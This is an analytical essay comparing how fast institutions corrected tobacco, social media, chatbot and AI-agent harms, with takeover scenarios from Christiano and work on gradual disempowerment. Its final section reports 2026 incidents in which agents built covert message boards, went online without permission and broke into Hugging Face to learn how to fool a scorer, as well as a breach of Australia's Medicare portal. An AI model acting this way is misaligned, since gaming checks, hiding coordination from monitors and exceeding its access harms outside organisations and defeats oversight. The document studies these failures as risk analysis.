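Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relied on AI progress being gradual, but he has also described how gradual progress could end in disaster. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure in its first part and an abrupt one in its second.

The argument for gradual harm begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Developers can train an AI system by trial and error to reduce the number of crimes people report, but they can't so easily train it to prevent crime, because nobody has a complete count of crimes. A system trained to reduce reports might make the streets safer, or it might hide police failures and discourage people from complaining. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the system pursues the measured target instead of the intended one.

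At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people also need AI to help choose the measures, and they can judge that help only by other measures. Eventually, huge numbers of AI systems that all pursue simple targets oppose attempts at reform. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because many people would be getting richer. He writes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest.

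The tobacco companies lobbied heavily, but they couldn't change the death records that Doll and Hill used to study British doctors who smoked. In Christiano's account, AI systems would increasingly produce the statistics as well, and would have been trained to make them look good, so researchers in Doll and Hill's position might find nothing unusual to report.

The abrupt part concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. *What failure looks like* argues that training might not remove such systems, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. While they are weak, they make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. Christiano thinks governments may not respond firmly until they get a clear warning shot, but if people are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones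 to alarm them. That would be a problem for Weil's proposal, which needs visible failures that people can sue over.

Finally, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes some automated systems into situations they were not trained for. They fail, and the failures spread to other systems. Systems that seek influence now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Both endings are sudden, but people had already lost the means to recover during the gradual build-up.

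### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. The paper attributes how well economies and governments serve people partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly to the fact that these institutions can't function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

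Their example is a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it. Most customers can pay because they work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, much less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

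The argument about governments is similar. A state that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits does not need its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Even past governments that treated their people terribly relied on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence limited how badly a government could fail its people before it collapsed, and that AI could remove that limit.

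Competition drives the process, because a firm that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Narayanan and Kapoor predict nearly the opposite, that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. Both predictions could be right at different times. Paying a supervisor makes sense while the supervisor catches expensive mistakes, but not once AI makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor.

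In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing. A court would recognise the victims of the severe outcome, but the milder one might not seem to have any, since most people would be no poorer than before.

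Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop a process they can see. A government could try to protect jobs, for example, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

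Gradual disempowerment isn't strictly a form of misalignment, because it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. It matters here because it would weaken the voters, unions and governments that would have to correct misaligned systems. It would also be hard to prevent by approving models one at a time, because no single model would have to be dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate kind of risk and reaches a similar conclusion. Much of the work of managing it would be deciding how society uses AI and making sure people's economic needs are met.

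### Tobacco's influence over its regulators

Christiano and Kulveit et al. both argue that AI could damage its users and also the institutions those users would turn to for help. Smoking damages people's lungs without weakening the courts, so Judge Kessler's power to rule against the cigarette companies in 2006 did not depend on how many people smoked.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the tobacco industry spent decades trying to weaken those institutions. Its research council gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars but steered much of the money away from studying whether cigarettes cause cancer. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and stopped states from demanding stronger ones. Congress also left tobacco out of the main consumer safety laws of the 1970s, and the FDA had no clear authority over cigarettes until 2009. Lewis Powell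 sat on the board of the cigarette maker Philip Morris before he joined the Supreme Court in 1972.

Some of this influence reached the courtroom. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed part of Rose Cipollone's case to go ahead, but it also ruled that a 1969 federal law on warning labels protected the companies from claims that they should have given clearer warnings after that year.

This difference of degree matters because the tobacco industry, though it could buy influence, could not take away its opponents' own sources of power. Smokers and non-smokers kept their votes and wages, and scientists could get money from governments and charities. Most importantly, the states' medical bills gave them a financial reason to sue, whereas a state that got most of its income from AI companies would have a financial reason not to. The tobacco settlement already has a weak version of this problem, because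 states receive less money when people smoke less.

### A deadline without a sudden event

A simple calculation shows why gradual weakening matters. Suppose that correcting some harm would take courts and regulators ten years of work at their present strength, but that they lose a fraction f of their strength every year. If they start after s years, the total amount of work they can ever do, measured in years at present strength, is

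(1 − f)^s ÷ f

Correction is possible only if this total is more than ten. If f is 5%, the total is 20 when they start at once. If they wait more than about 13½ years, it drops below ten and the work can never be finished. The table shows how long correction takes in each case.

| When institutions start | Time needed if they keep their strength | Time needed if they lose 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
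| At once | 10 years | About 14 years |
| After 5 years | 10 years | About 20 years |
| After 10 years | 10 years | About 35 years |
| After 14 years | 10 years | Never |

These numbers are invented, and real institutions don't weaken at a steady rate, but the example shows how a warning window can close in a year when nothing dramatic happens. The correction lag also grows the longer people wait. Tobacco was closer to the middle column. More smokers died with each year of delay, but the delay didn't make cigarettes much harder to regulate, and better evidence made regulation easier.

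The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about the value of f. If institutions lose more than 10% of their strength each year, even a correction that started immediately would come too late. If AI helps regulators detect fraud or defenders repair software, f could be negative, and correction would become easier over time. The resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are, in effect, attempts to keep f at or below zero.

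### Would people let it happen?

Societies rarely accept large losses without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual harm treat people as passive. In his reading, the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse, and hardly any lead people to push back.

Jedlička points to a long history of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also thinks countries differ too much for the same decline to happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers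 than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies.

People may react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of superintelligent AI disrupts society enough to change or stop AI development. The lawsuit that four nonprofit groups filed in November 2026 to halt work on advanced AI is a small example of people acting on a harm they expect.

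This is a fair criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario. It is hard to believe that 40% of jobs could disappear without causing a political upheaval well before the power went out. The criticism is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because many forms of resistance rely on the leverage they expect people to lose. The Hollywood writers won concessions because the studios still needed writers, but the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

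Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one. Christiano also expects pressure for reform, but doubts that it would be well directed. He thinks a country that slowed down AI on its own would fall behind economically and militarily. His later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, illustrates how a strong reaction could still be inadequate. In it, society handles AI more competently than he expects but still fails because the alignment problem turns out to be somewhat harder.

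### Unclear thresholds and dates

Critics also complain that the gradual accounts are vague about when the damage becomes irreversible, and this complaint is harder to answer. Critical thresholds are central to the accumulative hypothesis, but Kasirzadeh leaves setting them to later work. She suggests that regulators in different sectors should monitor AI's effects and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also suggests that researchers should simulate how the harms interact.

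The hypothesis is difficult to test without a known threshold. If society keeps recovering from each disruption, a supporter can say that it hasn't yet become fragile enough. Doctors in 1930 could count the asbestos workers with scarred lungs, but nobody can yet say how much disinformation or surveillance a democracy can withstand. A threshold can still exist even if nobody knows where it is. Before the cod stock collapsed, Canadian scientists didn't know how far it could fall and still recover.

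The economic part of gradual disempowerment is easier to check because governments publish labour's share of national income. A large and lasting fall below the usual 60% would be a sign of trouble. But a steady share would offer only limited reassurance, because Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the main effects until AI can replace people in most kinds of work.

It is also unclear how long a gradual loss of control would take. In the discussion below his 2019 essay, Christiano conceded that the slow part could look "pretty brief" to an outside observer. He expected AI to become dangerous only shortly before technological progress became explosively fast, and thought that something on the order of a year might pass between people losing the ability to steer society and AI taking control by force. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the in-between state would last at all. He argued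 that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would quickly use it to fix the remaining problems, and if they had lost the power to fix them, they would soon lose nearly everything else. A loss of control that was gradual in Christiano's sense could therefore be over in about a year, less time than the nearly two years Congress took to pass a new law after Bhopal.

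## Lawsuits over social media and chatbots: is correction getting faster?

Courts and state governments have responded to social media and chatbots much sooner than they did to cigarettes. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay most American states up to $17.1 billion over harm to young users, about nine years after the first prominent public warnings. The equivalent tobacco settlement came 48 years after such warnings. If institutions really have become faster, gradual AI harm would be less dangerous.

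The table compares the three histories, with the years since the first warning in brackets.

| | Tobacco | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 1950 | 2017 | 2023 |
| First lawsuit for a victim | 1954 (4) | 2022 (5) | 2024 (under 2) |
| Main state lawsuits | from 1994 (44) | 2023, against Meta (6) | 2026, against OpenAI (3) |
| First verdict for a victim | 1988, reversed in 1990 (38) | 2026, under appeal (9) | None so far |
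| Settlement with most states | 1998 (48) | 2026 (9) | None so far |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. In 2017, the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, asked almost 1,500 young people how five platforms affected them, and ranked Instagram the worst for mental health. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Both warnings were much weaker evidence than the 1950 studies of smoking. Scientists still disagree about the effects of social media. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

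Most of the speedup came before the states sued. They waited 44 years to sue the tobacco companies, then took about four and a half years to settle. With Meta they waited six years and took 34 months. The first lawsuit for a victim took at least as long after the warning as it had with tobacco, so a quick first lawsuit is a poor sign that correction will be quick.

### Social media: from internal research to settlement

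By 2019, Instagram's researchers had found that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned of this in September 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Meta said the newspaper had misrepresented the research. Court filings that became public in 2025 describe another internal study, from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it dropped that study because the method was flawed. The 2019 findings became public within about two years, whereas tobacco companies' research from the 1940s took about forty years to reach a jury.

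Families began suing in 2022. The federal cases were consolidated in Oakland, California, the same year, according to Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* (2026). Thirty-three states jointly sued Meta in federal court on 24 October 2023. They alleged that it had designed its apps to make children use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

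Two juries found against the companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, which had sued Meta separately in December 2023, jurors found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and imposed restrictions on AI chatbots.

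The other verdict came in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman the court identified as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

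The states' federal trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the design changes. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them, stop notifications during school hours, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a non-personalised feed.

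Reports of the settlement give different numbers of states, mostly because they count different things. Of the 33 states that sued in 2023, 29 were still in the federal case by the trial, with four in the courtroom and 25 awaiting their own trials. The main settlement also includes states outside that case. It is worth up to $17.1 billion and covers 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Adding Texas brings the totals to 48 states, 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, and New Mexico had already won its own case.

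It is unclear when the settlement took effect. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) says the judge approved it within hours, but Fortune (2026) still described her approval as pending two days later.

### How much the settlement corrects

Only $12 billion of Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is guaranteed. The rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The full amount is not much more than the roughly $16 billion Meta earned in the previous quarter. Spread over ten years, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, compared with at least $8 billion a year for the tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, so Meta settled for a small fraction of what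 it might have lost.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. It can examine the company's systems, raw data and internal documents, and it reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. JURIST says there will be public summaries.

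The tobacco settlement required the companies to publish documents. Meta's early settlement ended a trial in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would probably have testified. Settling early brings protection sooner but can leave the public knowing less about what the company did.

The changes may not work. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. A legal scholar interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thinks a determined teenager could find many ways around the limits, even though Meta has agreed to look for second accounts. The states told the court that few teenagers used "Take a Break", an earlier feature that Meta had promoted as a safeguard. It took nine years to agree on a remedy, and the full correction lag will be longer if the remedy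 fails.

### Chatbots: deaths, lawsuits and withdrawals

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot's design had made him dependent on it. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026, less than two years after Sewell's death and less than 15 months after the lawsuit was filed, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

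In November 2025, before it settled, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The change came 21 months after Sewell's death, and no court had ordered it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and argues that any harm resulted wholly or partly from his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Cigarette companies used much the same defence. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five months after Adam's death.

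By February 2026, a California judge had coordinated twelve similar lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December 2026.

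States joined in much earlier than they had with tobacco. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and helping users plan violence or suicide. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on 17 November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

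OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Oregon's complaint disputes how well they work. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the complaint cites tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The chatbot offered no source of help in a quarter of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. If those results are right, OpenAI's changes have at best reduced the problem.

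### Are these cases about misalignment?

Most of the chatbot suits blame deliberate design rather than misalignment. Oregon, for example, alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to hook users by telling them what they wanted to hear.

Excessive flattery can also be an accident of training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much too agreeable, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. This was a small case of misalignment in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI corrected it within days because users complained immediately and the company could replace the model on its own computers. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so undoing it could not have fixed whatever his parents blame for his death.

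Some of the newer suits address misalignment directly. The eight states mention AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company's computers in July. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" for putting infrastructure and the public at risk. California wants the court to order changes and take away any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

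The California suit was filed less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Like Weil's proposal for near misses, it would have a court act on a danger much larger than the damage so far. But a judgment may still be slow, and courts have little experience with such claims.

### Why the response is faster

Chatbots leave a written record of what each user was exposed to. A family can often recover months of conversations, while no smoker could show a jury a record of each cigarette and its effects. In their complaint, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle engineer who died in February 2026, count 10,761 messages in one month and allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

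Like flight recorders after a crash, these logs help show what happened. They also reduce the need for leaked documents to prove what the product said, though proving what the company knew still takes discovery or testimony from insiders.

Lawyers suing chatbot companies can also draw on earlier social media cases, whereas tobacco plaintiffs spent forty years without a comparable model. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and for years this blocked many cases against social media firms. In 2021, a federal appeal court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their complaint was about the app's design rather than users' posts. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles relied on the same distinction, as do many of the families suing OpenAI. One of the groups representing the Habib family is the Social Media Victims Law Center,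 which, as its name suggests, learned the method in social media cases. Bernard and Hendrix find that many of the states' claims against OpenAI echo those that Meta had just settled.

Another reason is that the alleged harm appeared quickly. Mathias Habib's family says his conversations with ChatGPT became troubling in January 2026, when he began asking about Stoic philosophy. He died on 22 April, and his parents sued in October, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The lawsuit came nine months after the first alleged sign, a period in which a smoker might not have developed a cough.

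The speed may therefore be due more to the type of injury than to the courts. A death is sudden and visible, and relatives look for an explanation. The states also allege that ChatGPT damages critical thinking, and Oregon quotes Sam Altman worrying that young people rely on it too much to make decisions. If those harms are real, they could take years to measure, and, as with lead, researchers might struggle to find unexposed people. Slow harms like these might still take as long to correct as those from tobacco.

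### Appeals, causation and settlements

None of the chatbot suits has yet established that a chatbot caused a death. A chat log can show that a chatbot produced a dangerous reply, but not what the user would have done otherwise. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been in danger anyway, and a chatbot may have helped others. Estimating the overall effect would require comparing large groups of people, as it did for smoking.

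Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. The medical examiner gave Bowen Wan's cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found a low level of her medicine. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible.

The social media verdicts could also be overturned on appeal, as Rose Cipollone's was. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube argued in Los Angeles that the case came too close to punishing them for what other people had posted. If the appeal court agrees, thousands of similar suits will be weaker. The chatbot suits might survive such a ruling better, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own system. OpenAI is challenging some of them on other grounds. In November 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a mass shooting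 at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The settlements leave legal questions and other claims unresolved. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and under its terms, the company's agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states and territories. Claims by individuals and school districts continue. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case in May 2026, and the next is due for trial in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026). Character.AI's settlement resolved the families' claims but produced no ruling for later plaintiffs to rely on.

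Some cases against the same companies have been slow. In October 2026, Meta lost a privacy case in New Mexico over data that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had collected from Facebook. This case is separate from the child-safety case there. The award was $25 billion, and Meta says it will appeal (NBC Palm Springs' *Meta Ordered to Pay $25 Billion in New Mexico Privacy Case* (2026)). The scandal became public in 2018, and the state sued in 2021. The award came more than eight years after the scandal broke, even though the facts were better known than in most of the cases above.

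Appeals and trials are still to come, so the fair comparison is with the tobacco litigation of the 1950s, when the first suits had been filed promptly and nobody knew that plaintiffs would keep losing for decades. There are good reasons to expect a better result this time, since Meta has already agreed to pay and states are already suing OpenAI.

### How far AI changes during a lawsuit

A court takes long enough to decide a case that the product may change completely in the meantime. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every d months, then over a case lasting T months it grows by a factor of

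2^(T ÷ d)

The states' suit against Meta took 34 months to settle. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, 34 months allows 8.5 doublings, or growth of about 360 times. At the older estimate of seven months per doubling, it allows just under five doublings, or growth of about 29 times. If an AI system could do one-hour tasks when the suit began, its successors could do tasks of nine working weeks by the settlement on the faster estimate, or a little under four working days on the slower one.

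The table applies the same formula to other responses.

| Response | Length | Growth at 4 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash to grounding | 4½ months | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Setzer suit to settlement | 14½ months | 12 times | 4 times |
| New Mexico's child-safety suit to verdict | 27½ months | about 120 times | 15 times |
| States' suit against Meta to settlement | 34 months | about 360 times | 29 times |
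| First state tobacco suit to settlement | 54 months | about 12,000 times | about 210 times |

The larger figures are extrapolations well beyond what anyone has measured, and task length doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for longer might also be safer. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when a user needs urgent medical care. The calculation shows only how different the product in use could be from the one the court is considering.

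OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, before any verdict on the model. The coordinated cases in San Francisco arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and the removal came ten days after reports that the judge had coordinated them. OpenAI had first withdrawn the model in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. Bowen Wan also used GPT-4o, and her parents sued more than eight months after the February removal. A verdict could still bring compensation and inform how developers design models, but it can't protect anyone from a model that OpenAI has already withdrawn.

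Cigarettes changed little while the tobacco cases went on, so evidence about the cigarettes of the 1950s was still useful in the 1990s. When a product changes quickly, a court can do more by controlling how the company behaves than by ruling on one version. Meta's settlement partly does this. Most of its terms last ten years, the courts can modify them, and the auditor can examine the apps as they change. The agreement even specifies how popular a new rival app must be with teenagers before Meta's obligations change. A similar order against an AI developer could require age checks, incident reports and outside testing for every future model, but its drafters would have to guess which dangers to test for.

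King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy", and the pace of the chatbot suits supports her. For harm to individual users, the tobacco precedent seems to apply, and correction has probably become faster. But these cases don't show how a large, sudden failure would unfold, and even 34 months is far too long when a danger has to be stopped within weeks.

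## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026: were the warnings caught in time?

In 2026, several AI companies found that their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' computers during testing or training. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so these were cases of misalignment in the ordinary sense, unlike most of the chatbot suits. The incidents are also dated, so a warning window can be compared with a correction lag using real figures.

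The figures in brackets show the time since the unauthorised action began.

| | Action | Developer noticed | Outsiders learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI (10 days) | Model shut down by 29 July, two-week pause in some training |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (54 days) | Government 10 September (84 days), public 24 September (98 days) | Government taskforce, AI safety law planned for 2027 |
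| Anthropic: three organisations breached during tests | From April | By late July | 30 July (3 to 4 months) | Some tests and training paused in August |
| Google: three companies entered during a test | May | Unclear | September (about 4 months) | Unclear |
| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | Same day (15 minutes) | About 25 September (5 days) | Run stopped within 3 hours, wider pause until 1 October |

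Google's Gemini model got into companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Meta has disclosed something similar, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Most of what follows is about OpenAI's cases because OpenAI has published the most about its own.

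### The signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had test questions that were impossible to answer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident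 and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and its message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
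- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a piece of shared software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The people leading the response didn't grasp the significance of the messages.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. The intrusion began three days later.

OpenAI had 46 days from 26 May to prevent the intrusion and took 54 to begin stopping the tests. Counting from the June alert, it had 14 days and took 22. People could still stop the agents after the intrusion, so the warning window in the strict sense had not closed. But if the harm had been impossible to stop once it began, six weeks of warning would not have been enough, even though staff at the company had seen the signs.

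The delay probably also made the problem worse. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat later. A model in training can learn from misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. This differs from tobacco, where a regulator's delay doesn't make a cigarette more harmful.

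Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its own network.

By then most of the attack had ended by itself. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 July to many agents, including the main coordinators, reaching the end of their runs, and to the agents having found little that would help them fool the scorer. As at Bhopal, where the leak ended because the tank was empty, the attack's own limits did more to end it than the response did. The agents that later gained control of part of OpenAI's own network did have to be removed, which OpenAI did within a day or so of the alert.

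OpenAI needed time to shut everything down even though the agents were on its own computers. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A firm that doesn't know where every copy of its system is running may need more than a few hours to switch it off.

### Months before anyone outside knew

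On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

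Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI identified it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI had begun that review because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

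OpenAI then waited another 30 days before telling the government. Documents released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that it emailed an address meant for public tip-offs. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after it arrived. About three months passed between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it, and OpenAI knew for well over a third of that time.

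OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand more first, and that waiting was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. That is a serious problem for any system of correction that relies on victims to complain.

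In one case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a disused German wiki for software developers. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

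Traces of an AI agent don't always show whose it is. The AI evaluation group Transluce found unexpected agent activity on the websites of several US federal departments and state governments, but according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, some of it can't be clearly linked to OpenAI. Smokers usually knew which brand they had smoked, and so whom to sue, but a court can't hold anyone liable for an agent's actions if nobody can identify whose agent it was.

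### A faster alarm and a slow stop

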